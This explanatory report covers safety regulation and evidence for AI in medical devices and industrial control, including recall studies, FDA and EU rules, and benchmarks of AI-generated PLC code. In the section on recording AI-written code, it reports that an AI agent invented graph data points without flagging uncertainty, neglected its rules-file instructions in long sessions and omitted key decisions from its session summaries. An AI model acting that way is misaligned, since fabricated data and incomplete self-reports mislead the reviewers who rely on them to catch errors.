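Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units and so find more faults.

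Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had a recall, after a median of 458 days. They also estimated the risk within a year for a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no reported problems:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk within a year |
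|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, recall rates differ threefold between devices with and without a study. Adjusted for other features of the devices, the estimated difference is about a third, with wide margins of error. The estimate is smaller partly because the statistical method deliberately shrinks weak effects. The raw difference may partly reflect which kinds of device companies test, because devices that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often (12.1%) than software on its own (2.1%).

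Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem reported for recalled devices was that people used them in ways the manufacturer did not expect, which affected 12 of the 43. Validating a model on stored records would not reveal such problems, because nobody uses the device during the test.

Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared the causes of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with those for other devices. Software design accounted for 42% of recalls of AI-enabled devices, 32% of recalls of software-related devices and 7% of recalls of all 510(k) devices. These figures cannot show how often the models were at fault, because the FDA's list of causes has no entry for unsuitable training data or wrong predictions. "Software design" could mean a badly trained model or an ordinary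 programming error in the user interface.

Public records rarely help show whether a trained model works for different patient groups. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, only 13 of 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Of those 13 studies, one gave separate results by sex and two by age.

### Generative models and the FDA's discussion paper

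The dose adviser gives one number, and the same inputs always produce the same suggestion. A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, writes free text and may answer the same question differently each time. A tester cannot list all its possible inputs or outputs.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that contain such models, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It suggests judging risk on two axes: what the software does, and how bad the consequences are if somebody relies on a wrong output. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the four positions on the first axis, which could apply to a generative version of the dose adviser as follows:

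| Position | What the dose adviser might do |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Estimate the patient's risk of slowed breathing |
| Informational, action-directing | Tell the nurse to reduce the rate to 1.5 mg an hour |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | Reduce the rate while a nurse watches and can intervene |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Set the rate with nobody watching |

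A wrong output has severe consequences in all four rows, so the risk rises only because fewer people can catch the error. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme with ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The FDA is considering an evaluation modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The manufacturer would first run the device on fixed sets of test questions, then confirm its performance with real patients' data, simulated patients or a clinical study. The manufacturer could also run the device alongside normal care without showing staff the results. Lenz observes that these two stages amount to verification and validation under new names.

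Her more serious objection is that the paper does not explain how to write the design inputs for a generative device, even though the acceptance criteria have to come from those inputs. For the dose adviser, a manufacturer can require that at most 1% of suggestions in each group are unsafe. For free text, the team first has to define what makes an answer unsafe, including the omission of a necessary warning. Without that definition, a high score on the test questions would not show that the device is safe enough.

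Many manufacturers will build on another company's general-purpose model, which the supplier may change at any time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. The model's supplier could voluntarily file information with the FDA, and manufacturers could cite it with the supplier's permission. This arrangement resembles how manufacturers handle SOUP, except that one model update could change every answer. A pump maker would need a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has finished its own tests.

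The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. This approach would suit the first position in the table better than the last, because monitoring detects a fatal dose only after someone has received it.

More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model suppliers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that companies may design products to fall just inside a lighter category. That concern is justified, because a nurse is almost as likely to act on "the risk of slowed breathing is 80%" as on "reduce the rate".

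The Chamber also asks the FDA not to treat software as riskier merely because patients use it. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the opposing argument, that patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber's best example is software that gives patients information to discuss at a later appointment, where a doctor could still correct it, but its argument fails for advice that patients follow at home the same evening.

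According to Covington, the paper leaves questions open, including which generative functions count as devices and how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence requires. Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal year 2027.

### The EU's AI Act and the device rules

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based safety components of products (European Commission, *AI Act*). A medical device that contains a trained model is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, as with the class IIb pump. The duties include data quality, event logging and human oversight, and many overlap with those in the Medical Device Regulation.

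In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to amendments that postpone some of the AI Act's obligations (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments move the start of the high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply in their present form to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. Most high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products on that list, though the Commission could later add comparable requirements to the device rules. On the day of the health committee's vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

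A pump maker planning a release for 2029 therefore doesn't know which set of rules will apply. Data specifications, results by subgroup and monitoring records would be useful under either set, and a notified body already has grounds to ask for them because the Medical Device Regulation requires state-of-the-art software.

### Standards for plants and medicine factories

The standards for plants cover trained models in much less detail. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in a running system at SIL 2 and above. IEC's list of changes in the new Part 1 includes a clarification of AI as a class of software technology. IEC limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. The same entry in the list names specific clauses for human factors and security, but none for AI.

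The main outside guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It considers what the AI does, from making decisions inside a safety function to running in a separate system that cannot affect one. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, extra measures can fill the gaps for the second, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. Unlike a network with millions of parameters, a formula with four trained parameters could fall into the first class, because engineers can check its output over the whole range of inputs. The report contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain them.

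The EU's draft Annex 22, from 2025, proposed stricter rules for medicine makers. It would add rules on AI to the good manufacturing practice guide and bar generative models, and models that keep learning during use, from critical applications. A generative model could help draft a training plan, for example, but not decide whether a batch is fit for sale.

Companies asked for more freedom during the consultation, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reconsidering the ban. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency planned a workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the second day closed to the public. If the EMA relaxes the ban, inspectors will have to judge case by case the evidence that a safeguard works, which is harder than checking compliance with a ban.

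### A model that advises the tank's operator

Suppose the tank's owner installs a model that predicts the level 30 minutes ahead from the control system's level readings, the delivery schedule and the pipeline's pump data. The operator sees the forecast on a screen. The alarm and the trip keep their own sensors and have no connection to the model.

The company cannot count the forecast as another layer of protection, because the model depends on the same level sensor as the control system. The forecast can also make overflows more frequent if operators come to trust it and respond less reliably to the alarm. If the PFD of their response rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.00015 times a year, three times as often as the company tolerates, even with the trip unchanged. The company should therefore run alarm drills with the forecast switched off.

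The model's accuracy also needs checking. If it learned from deliveries that raise the level by 0.05 m a minute and the pipeline company doubles the rate, the model may predict at 5.0 m that the liquid will take 40 minutes to reach 7.0 m, when it will take 20. A few lines of ordinary code can compare each forecast with the measured level and remove the forecast from the screen when they differ by more than 0.2 m, which in this case happens after four minutes.

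### Replacing the trip with a model

If the model decided when to close the trip's valve, it would become part of a SIL 2 safety function, with several consequences:

- **Independence:** If the model still used the control system's sensor, a stuck sensor would disable both. Suppose one in five level control failures has this cause. The tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 times a year, 40 times the tolerable number, even if operators answered the separate alarm as reliably as before.
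- **Test data:** The tank needs its trip about once in 100 years, so the plant's records contain few or no real examples of it. The engineers would have to train and test the model on simulated overfills, and a mistake in the simulator could affect both.
- **Number of tests:** The PLC and its program may use 0.00165 of the trip's PFD, which takes 1,815 test demands without a failure to show at 95% confidence. A fixed comparison with 7.0 m can also rely on review and model checking, but a large trained model would have to rely mainly on these tests. Retraining it four times a year would require 7,260.
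- **Development methods:** The techniques that IEC 61508 lists for SIL 2 include tests that execute every statement, which reveal almost nothing about a trained model. The assessor would have to accept other evidence, with little in the standard to judge it by.

The benefit of a trained model would be small. It could take the filling rate into account and use more of the top 1.5 m of the tank, but so could a formula that sets the trip point at 8.5 m minus the rise in level over 30 minutes of filling. At 0.02 m a minute, the formula gives 7.9 m, and engineers can check it on one page. Both would need a reliable measurement of the filling rate.

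It is safer to let the model close the control system's own inlet valve early, but not open either valve or delay the trip. A missed prediction then leaves the tank as well protected as before, provided the operators stay alert, and a false one only interrupts a delivery. If the model checks once a minute during 500 hours of deliveries a year and makes one false prediction in 20,000 checks, it would interrupt about 1.5 deliveries a year.

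## Using AI to write code, requirements and safety documents

The dose adviser contains a trained model that runs at the bedside, but a language model can also help write a product's software without being part of the product. If a programmer asks a chatbot to write the pump's dose check in C, the pump runs ordinary C code that colleagues can read, test and trace to PUMP-112. The adviser's special problems, such as unsafe suggestions for one group of patients, do not arise. The main risk is that the people who check the code will miss its mistakes.

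### What the rules require of an AI tool

Under IEC 61508, a language model that writes the trip's program belongs in tool class T3 with compilers, and one that writes tests belongs in T2. A model that drafts requirements is harder to classify. Tools for storing requirements belong in T1, but they keep only what the engineer typed, whereas a language model might write a trip point of 7.5 m that nobody chose. The wrong number would then end up in the program unless a reader caught it.

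A company can hardly show that a language model classed as a T3 tool meets its specification, because no supplier of a general-purpose model specifies the correct answer to every request. The company therefore has to control the tool's failures by checking each output as thoroughly as it would a new colleague's work.

Under IEC 62304, the development plan for class C software must list the tools and methods, so it should include the AI tool. The standard's requirements to review and test each unit apply whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. ISO 13485 also requires a person to review and approve each controlled document before use.

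The FDA enforced the equivalent rule for medicines in its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The recipient, a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and production records, but nobody had properly reviewed these documents. The company had also sold products without validating its manufacturing process, and said the AI agent "never told" it that the law required validation. If it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear every AI output it uses to create such documents.

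The inspectors also found insects and filth, so AI was far from the company's only problem. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Kalie Richardson interprets the letter as an objection to missing review, not to AI drafting. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), companies remain fully responsible for what AI tools produce, including omissions. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth from the FDA to mention AI. Morgan Lewis notes that the earlier ones dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device.

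The practice probably extends beyond tiny firms. Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents* describes quality teams that draft deviation reports and submissions with general-purpose AI tools they have never validated. It identifies the main gap as an undocumented process step rather than unreliable output. A trade article cannot show how common this is, but a written procedure that names the permitted tools, the permitted tasks and the person who approves the result would be a simple remedy.

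### Tools that change and reviewers that are the same model

A team can keep the same compiler version for a whole project, but suppliers of hosted language models replace and withdraw versions, and the same request can produce different code on different days. Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 62304 was written with tools that change in this way in mind.

Reproducing an AI model's output is less of a problem for code, because the team stores the finished code and never has to generate it again. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) see little value in putting AI models under version control like other support software, since even an unchanged model can give a different answer. They do suggest noting the version used.

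A note is not enough when a model does a recurring job, such as looking for errors in every code change. A new version might overlook errors that the old one found, and nobody would notice. The team could keep 50 small programs with known errors and run the model on them after each update. If the old version found 45 and the new one finds 38, the team should find out why before relying on the new version.

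IEC 61508 defines independence in terms of persons, departments and organisations, so it does not settle whether two sessions of one model count as one reviewer or two. If a model misunderstands the requirement in one block out of 20 and the reviewing engineer overlooks one in ten of these errors, one block in 200 remains wrong. If a second session of the same model reviews the blocks instead and repeats the misunderstanding six times out of ten, three blocks in 100 remain wrong, six times as many. Using another supplier's model may help, but both models may have been trained on much of the same text. Until someone measures how often the models make the same errors, AI review should supplement human review rather than replace it.

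The legal scholar Ludvigsen (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* that developing security software with language models conflicts with good practice and with traceability duties in EU law, and that in some situations developers should not use them. Part of the argument rests on studies from 2022 and 2023 in which GitHub's assistant Copilot managed only simple programs, and newer models are far more capable. The traceability concern still applies, because even a stronger model's explanation of why it produced a line of code is unreliable. However, developers can trace the line to a requirement and a test, which is the link that device and plant auditors look for.

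### Generating control logic from written descriptions

ABB, a large maker of control systems, has built a tool that turns a plant's written description into function block diagrams. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, explain how it works:

1. The tool divides the description into sections, each covering one part of the plant.
2. The language model picks the blocks it needs from a library and identifies the control strategy, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio.
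3. In separate requests, the model creates the blocks, connects them, sets their parameters and adds interlocks and alarms. It writes all this in a compact text notation.
4. Ordinary code converts the text into a diagram that an engineer can open and correct.

The researchers tested it with GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released several better models. They could not publish customers' documents, so they had a language model write ten plant descriptions with 65 sections in total, covering refining, desalination, steelmaking and other processes. Control engineers checked the descriptions and a reference diagram for each section.

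| Compared with the reference diagrams | Result |
|---|---|
| Control strategy identified | All 65 sections |
| Connections that belong to the strategy | 98.6% correct |
| Alarm settings | 168 of 173 correct (97.1%) |

Some of the wrong alarm settings were values that appeared nowhere in the description. At the same error rate, a plant with 1,000 alarm settings would have about 29 wrong ones, and each would look as plausible as the correct ones.

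The comparison by Koziolek and colleagues also did not score the logic between the main blocks, such as "and", "or" and timers, because engineers can build it correctly in many ways. The tank's trip consists almost entirely of such logic. Where the test library lacked a suitable safety feature, the model generated its own logic or omitted the feature. Nobody ran the diagrams against a simulated plant, although the researchers expect users to do so before installation.

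The reported saving of 94% to 96% of the engineers' time needs a correction too. The researchers estimate that checking a diagram takes a median of 42.8 minutes, that drawing it by hand takes two to three times as long, and that fixing obvious errors in a generated one takes five minutes. They leave the checking time out because engineers have to do it either way. Including it gives:

| | Drawn by hand | Generated |
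|---|---|---|
| Drawing or fixing | 86 to 128 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checking | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Total | 128 to 171 minutes | 48 minutes |

The saving is then 63% to 72%, which is still large, but checking takes nine tenths of the remaining time. A reviewer can check about 11 diagrams in an eight-hour day, so if a manager expects 40, reviewers will sign off diagrams they haven't properly reviewed.

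Spec2Control does not yet handle step-by-step sequences, such as starting up a reactor. *LLM4SFC* (Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025), by Bosch researchers, addresses these by generating sequential function charts, a graphical PLC language of steps and transitions. With several open and commercial models, 75% to 94% of attempts produced a valid chart, meaning one that engineering software can read. A valid chart can still be unsafe, as a chart for Kletz's reactor would have been, with its instruction to keep the cooling water flow unchanged when an alarm came in.

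### Running generated programs against a simulated plant

A program can contain the right commands in the right order and still fail because a machine responds slowly. For example, a program might close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual to close, the lift rises without the workpiece. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors by running generated programs on a simulated plant whose sensors respond to what the program does.

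The 100 tasks, half on controlling movement and half on handling workpieces, use patterns from 2,201 industrial project files. Varying the starting position, the speed of the devices and similar conditions gave 473 cases. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, and reference programs solved every case without breaking a safety rule. Six language models each wrote three programs per task, with one attempt at each program and no tools.

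The results for GPT-5.5 show how quickly performance falls when independent jobs share equipment, which is how the researchers define a hard task:

| Difficulty | Movement: task completed | Movement: safety rule broken | Handling: task completed | Handling: safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (one function) | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium (several functions, one job) | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
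| Hard (several jobs, shared equipment) | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

Counting safety violations separately is useful because a program can finish the job and still do something dangerous on the way. But a low violation rate can be misleading, since a program that achieves little has few chances to do harm. GPT-4o broke no safety rule in the easy movement tasks, but it completed only 8% of them. The tank's trip fails dangerously when it does nothing, so a safety engineer has to read both the completion and violation columns.

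Checks built into the generation process did not clearly help. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in adapted versions of four published workflows, which add steps such as compiling the program, formally verifying it or retrieving examples. Among cases whose programs had passed a basic check of format and connections, 39% ended in failure or a safety violation when GPT-5.5 simply wrote the program, compared with 41% to 49% when it used the workflows. The adaptations ran on limited budgets, so the original tools might do better.

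When a model generates both a program and the properties used to check it, the same mistake can appear in both. In one handover task, the machine had to release a workpiece before the receiver's sensor could confirm its arrival, but the generated program waited for the confirmation before releasing it. The workflow had also generated the properties for the formal check, and these contained the same wrong order. The program therefore passed verification even though it could never complete the task. An engineer who wrote the properties from a description of the machine might have found the contradiction.

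The other models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell stronger models, so the percentages probably understate what a developer can get today. The benchmark has no task like an overfill trip, and the researchers have not compared its simulated machines with real ones. An overfill trip is a single function with a few inputs, so it most resembles the easy tasks. Even on those, GPT-5.5 failed in about one case in six, which is too often to install a generated program without testing it.

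### Drafting hazard analyses and checking device rules

Much of the work on medical device software is documentation, which suits language models. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on using language models for safety analysis, mostly outside medicine. The models quickly produced useful candidate hazards, but recurring problems included missed rare hazards, duplicates and weak countermeasures. In 38 of the papers, the main technique was a well-written prompt, and the models had no access to the company's own documents.

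The researchers, most of them at the Fraunhofer institute IESE in Germany, propose to attach to every generated statement the information a reviewer needs to judge it. Their example is an infusion pump whose maker changes how it detects a blocked line. Adapted slightly, an entry would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Generated statement | A later blockage alarm may leave a patient without the drug for longer |
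| Sources | Requirement on alarm timing; test of the alarm delay; complaint about a late alarm |
| Assumption | Nurses rely on the alarm to notice a blockage |
| Warning flags | No source covers low flow rates; possible duplicate |
| Reviewer's decision | Merge with the existing hazard |
| Reason | The existing entry lacks this cause |

The most useful line is the one that flags low flow rates. Suppose the pump has to push 0.2 ml into the blocked tubing before the pressure sets off the alarm. This takes about seven seconds at 100 ml an hour, but six minutes at 2 ml an hour. If a higher alarm threshold raises the volume to 0.3 ml, the alarm sounds about four seconds later at the fast rate and three minutes later at the slow one. A reviewer who sees only a fluent sentence about "a slight delay" may never do this calculation.

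Gangopadhyay and colleagues also want a model's risk scores treated only as suggestions, because a plausible wrong score could lead a manufacturer to leave out a protective measure. They have no results yet. They plan to compare their design with plain prompting and with a model that can search the company's documents, using devices absent from the models' training data. They will measure the number of hazards found, the number of unsupported claims and the reviewers' time.

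Another system already has test results. Chattoraj and Joshi (2026), in *LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance*, stored the FDA's rules for about 1,700 types of device as a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. A language model translates a description of a device into a database query, and the answer gives the device's class (I, II or III, by rising risk), the kind of submission it needs and the relevant rules. They compared three methods on 120 descriptions that an expert had labelled:

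| Method | Correct device class |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules that look for keywords | 72.4% |
| Language model alone | 79.5% |
| Language model with the knowledge graph | 89.1% |

The study used Mistral 7B, a small model with freely available weights, and the researchers expect larger models to handle ambiguous descriptions better. Looking up answers gave clearly better results than relying on the model's memory. But 80 of the 120 descriptions came from the FDA's classification database, and the knowledge graph drew on the same kind of source, so much of the test measured retrieval rather than judgement. Errors arose when a description omitted the device's intended use or invasiveness, when the definitions of two classes overlapped, and when the graph lacked a link.

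About one device in nine was still classified wrongly. For a manufacturer, the time saved doesn't justify the risk, because a specialist can confirm a device's class in an hour, while a mistake can send the whole project down the wrong approval route. A better use of AI would be to list the rules that might apply, with links, and let the specialist remove those that don't.

### Recording which parts AI wrote

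Reviewers can check AI-written code more closely only if someone has marked it. Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory developed a way to do this under NQA-1, the American quality standard for nuclear facilities. They used it on a program that predicts how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant.

- Each commit, or saved set of changes, states how far AI was involved and links to a numbered entry that explains the purpose.
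- The repository holds the full log of the AI session as well as the code.
- A rules file in the repository tells the AI agent which standards and tests apply.
- Automatic checks reject a commit that lacks the required information.
- A person other than the one who directed the AI reviews the change. No AI agent can take this role.
- The person who directed the AI counts as the author and answers for the change.

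The researchers then added two test cases that compare the program's predictions with published experiments. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 for one and Codex with ChatGPT 5.4 for the other. Both models now have stronger successors. With AI, a developer who hardly knew the physics needed about six hours, while a comparable case had earlier taken an experienced developer four to five days. The researchers stress that this was not a controlled comparison.

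A quick reading would miss these errors. In the first case, the agent left out a term for the repair of defects in the material because the paper it worked from was ambiguous. The program ran but overestimated the trapped tritium until human review and testing exposed the omission. In the second, the agent had to read data points from a graph and invented some of them without indicating any uncertainty, so the researchers read the graph by hand. A model that works from a flawed description tends to copy the flaw, so the reviewer has good reason to check the code against the plant or the patient instead of the same document.

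During long sessions, the agents neglected instructions in the rules file, so the researchers recommend automatic checks for anything compulsory. The AI's summaries of its own sessions also left out important decisions. A pump maker that adopts the method should therefore keep the full logs, at least for class C code, and decide beforehand how long to store them.

The method adds little work under IEC 62304, which already requires version control and links between changes and requests. It lets a manufacturer find every affected unit if a model later turns out to make a particular kind of mistake.

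### An AI-written block for the tank's trip

The block in this example determines whether the trip holds the inlet valve closed. Its inputs are the level, a signal fault, the bypass, the shutdown button and the reset button. The bypass timer is a separate block.

1. **Fix the requirement.** The engineers first close the gap in TANK-01 over resets by adding: "Any active reason to close overrides the reset. The reset works only with a valid level signal below 6.8 m." A process engineer approves the new version before anyone opens the AI tool.
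2. **Generate the block.** The programmer gives the model the approved text and the list of certified blocks it may use, but not the tests. The programmer reads the result and saves it with the request.
3. **Test it independently.** A colleague who has not seen the program works out the expected results from the requirement. The level can be below 6.8 m, between 6.8 and 7.0 m, or higher. The other four inputs and the previous state of the trip can each be on or off, which makes 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations. A simulator runs them all in seconds, followed by separate tests at the exact limits and of the five-second timer.
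4. **Check it formally.** An engineer who wrote neither the request nor the program states the properties for a model checker, then plants errors in the block to see whether the properties catch them.
5. **Record and release it.** A named reviewer compares the evidence with the requirement and signs. The block then goes through the same factory and site tests as any other.

The third and fourth steps matter because a likely error is easy to overlook. PLC languages offer two standard latches: SR, in which the "set" input takes priority if both inputs are on, and RS, in which the reset does. If the model chooses RS, the trip still closes the valve at 7.0 m, keeps it closed as the level falls and resets below 6.8 m. But if the reset button is stuck and the level is at 5 m, pressing the shutdown button does nothing.

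Only four of the 96 combinations reveal the fault. They have a valid signal below 6.8 m and both buttons pressed, with the bypass on or off and the trip previously open or closed. The faulty block still satisfies the obvious property that the valve command is "close" whenever the level is at 7.0 m or above and the bypass is off, because the reset has no effect at that level. The engineer needs a second property, that the command is "close" whenever somebody presses the shutdown button.

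The record for the finished block fits on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | TANK-01, with the approved version number |
| AI tool | Supplier, model, version and date |
| Request and session log | Stored with the program |
| Changes by hand | Every difference between the generated and the released block |
| Author | The programmer who directed the AI |
| Tests | Name of the tester, version of the simulator, 96 results and the extra tests |
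| Formal check | Properties, their author, the tool's version and the planted errors it caught |
| Reviewer | Name, date and decision |

AI saves little time here because an experienced engineer could draw this block by hand in less time than the checks take. It is more useful on a site with hundreds of similar blocks, or for writing the simulator scripts that run the tests. If a later model generates a tidier version of the latch, the team has to treat it as a change and repeat steps 2 to 5, so there is good reason to keep a block that already works.

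## Whether following the rules makes the software safer

No experiment has measured how many injuries IEC 62304, IEC 61511 or the quality-system rules prevent. Researchers have tested individual practices, such as traceability, and counted recalls of finished devices. A few have examined the standards themselves.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Every infusion pump on sale in the United States or the EU comes from a manufacturer that has to follow design and quality rules, so researchers have no unregulated pumps to compare them with. Comparing pumps from before and after a rule took effect does not isolate the rule's effect, because newer pumps also have more code and more network connections.

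Serious accidents are too rare to settle the question either. Suppose 1,000 tanks have trips developed under IEC 61511 and each overflows 0.00005 times a year, the rate the company in the example tolerates. Another 1,000 have trips developed without the standard and overflow twice as often. On average, the first group would have one overflow every 20 years and the second would have one every 10 years. Researchers would have to watch all 2,000 tanks for about 470 years to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

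They would also need to know which practices each team followed and how many errors its software contained. Companies rarely publish either. A plant's assessment reports belong to its owner. Inspectors and notified bodies can read a manufacturer's design file, but the public cannot.

Recalls, in which a company removes or corrects a product already on the market, are public, but better reporting raises their number. If two companies sell pumps with the same 16-bit error, one may investigate a nurse's complaint and recall its pumps, while the other records a similar complaint as a typing mistake. Only the more careful company would then have a recall on its record.

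GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of them. The report describes a maker of warming blankets that had not told the FDA that its blankets were burning patients and had no proper procedure for doing so. An FDA investigator discovered this in 2023, and the company recalled the blankets in December 2024. Without an inspection, the burns might never have appeared in any count.

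### An experiment on traceability

Mäder (2015) summarises a controlled experiment he ran with Alexander Egyed in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*. They gave 71 people real programming tasks from two existing software projects, half of the tasks with traceability links and half without. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on solving the problem and less on programming skill.

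With the links, people were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions (for example, 60 instead of 40). This is good evidence that the links caused the improvement, because the researchers decided which tasks came with them.

The gain for a pump maker is less certain, because the participants worked on code that other people had written, and programmers who know their own code may need the links less. But an engineer who takes over the pump's software after ten years would also be working on other people's code.

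Links also take time to create. If a company spends 100 hours creating them and they save 24% of the time on changes that would typically take an hour, it recovers those hours only after about 420 changes. The gain in correctness matters more for safety, since one wrong change to the dose check can do far more harm than losing 100 hours of work.

### Defects in open-source projects

Mäder and Patrick Rempel then looked for the same effect in medium and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the component's number of defects. According to Mäder, traceability had a significant effect on the defect rate.

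This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned the links at random. Careful developers may both record links and test more thoroughly. Suppose careful teams leave two defects in every 1,000 lines and other teams leave six, whether or not they record links. If careful teams link 80% of their components and the others 20%, and both groups write equally many components, the averages are:

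| Components | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| With links | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 |
| Without links | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 |

Links would appear to cut defects almost by half even if they had no effect. A statistical analysis can correct for differences that the researchers have measured, but carefulness is hard to measure.

The result also applies to links that exist during programming. Links that a manufacturer adds shortly before an FDA submission do not help its programmers with the code they have already written.

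### What recall statistics show

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) made the most detailed public count of computer failures in medical devices, using FDA recalls from 2006 to 2011. They merged 13,413 database records into 5,294 separate recalls and searched the stated reasons for 461 computer-related words. They read 4,200 candidates and kept 1,116. Further searches, for example for recalls that manufacturers had resolved with a software update, added 94.

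The 1,210 computer-related recalls make up 22.9% of the total. Software faults caused 778 of them, or 14.7% of all recalls. In the most serious recalls, class I, using the device has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death.

| Faulty part | Recalls | Of which class I | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 778 | 14 (1.8%) | 2.3 million |
| Hardware | 179 | 8 (4.5%) | 4.2 million |
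| Battery or power supply | 70 | 8 (11.4%) | 2.4 million |
| Sensors, screens, connections | 41 | 2 (4.9%) | 0.3 million |
| Other or unclear | 142 | 10 (7.0%) | 2.8 million |

Software caused most of the recalls, but software recalls were less likely than battery recalls to involve a very dangerous fault. This might be because the stricter rules for dangerous software are effective, or because many software recalls concern products such as image archives, where a fault seldom kills anyone. We cannot tell which from the data, because the FDA's database does not record how a company developed its software.

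The rules are far from eliminating dangerous faults in infusion pumps. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 15 pump recalls for computer-related faults that they classed as safety-critical, affecting 945,300 devices. Over the same six years, the FDA received reports linking computer problems in pumps to 23 deaths and 574 injuries. As in the BD Alaris case, such reports are only a rough guide to the actual harm.

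After IEC 62304 appeared, computer-related recalls rose from 153 in 2006 to 319 in 2011. Other recalls also rose, from 548 to 871, so the computer-related share grew only from 22% to 27%, after dipping to 19% in 2010. That year the FDA began an initiative to process recalls faster and communicate them better (FDA, 2014), which may also have affected the figures.

Estimates of software's share differ widely. The table adds figures from a chapter in a National Academies report, from FDA data that FDAnews reported, and from the recall study by Chen and colleagues. The newest figure, from the trade magazine 24x7 (2026), is based on an index by the recall-management firm Sedgwick.

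| Period or data | Software's share of recalls | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1997 | 6% | National Academies |
| 1999–2005 | 11.3% | National Academies |
| 2006–2011 | 14.7% (778 of 5,294) | Alemzadeh and colleagues |
| 2011 | 24% | FDAnews |
| 510(k) devices in the FDA's open database | 9% (3,715 of 43,100) | Chen and colleagues |
| January to March 2026 | 11% (24 of 219) | 24x7 |

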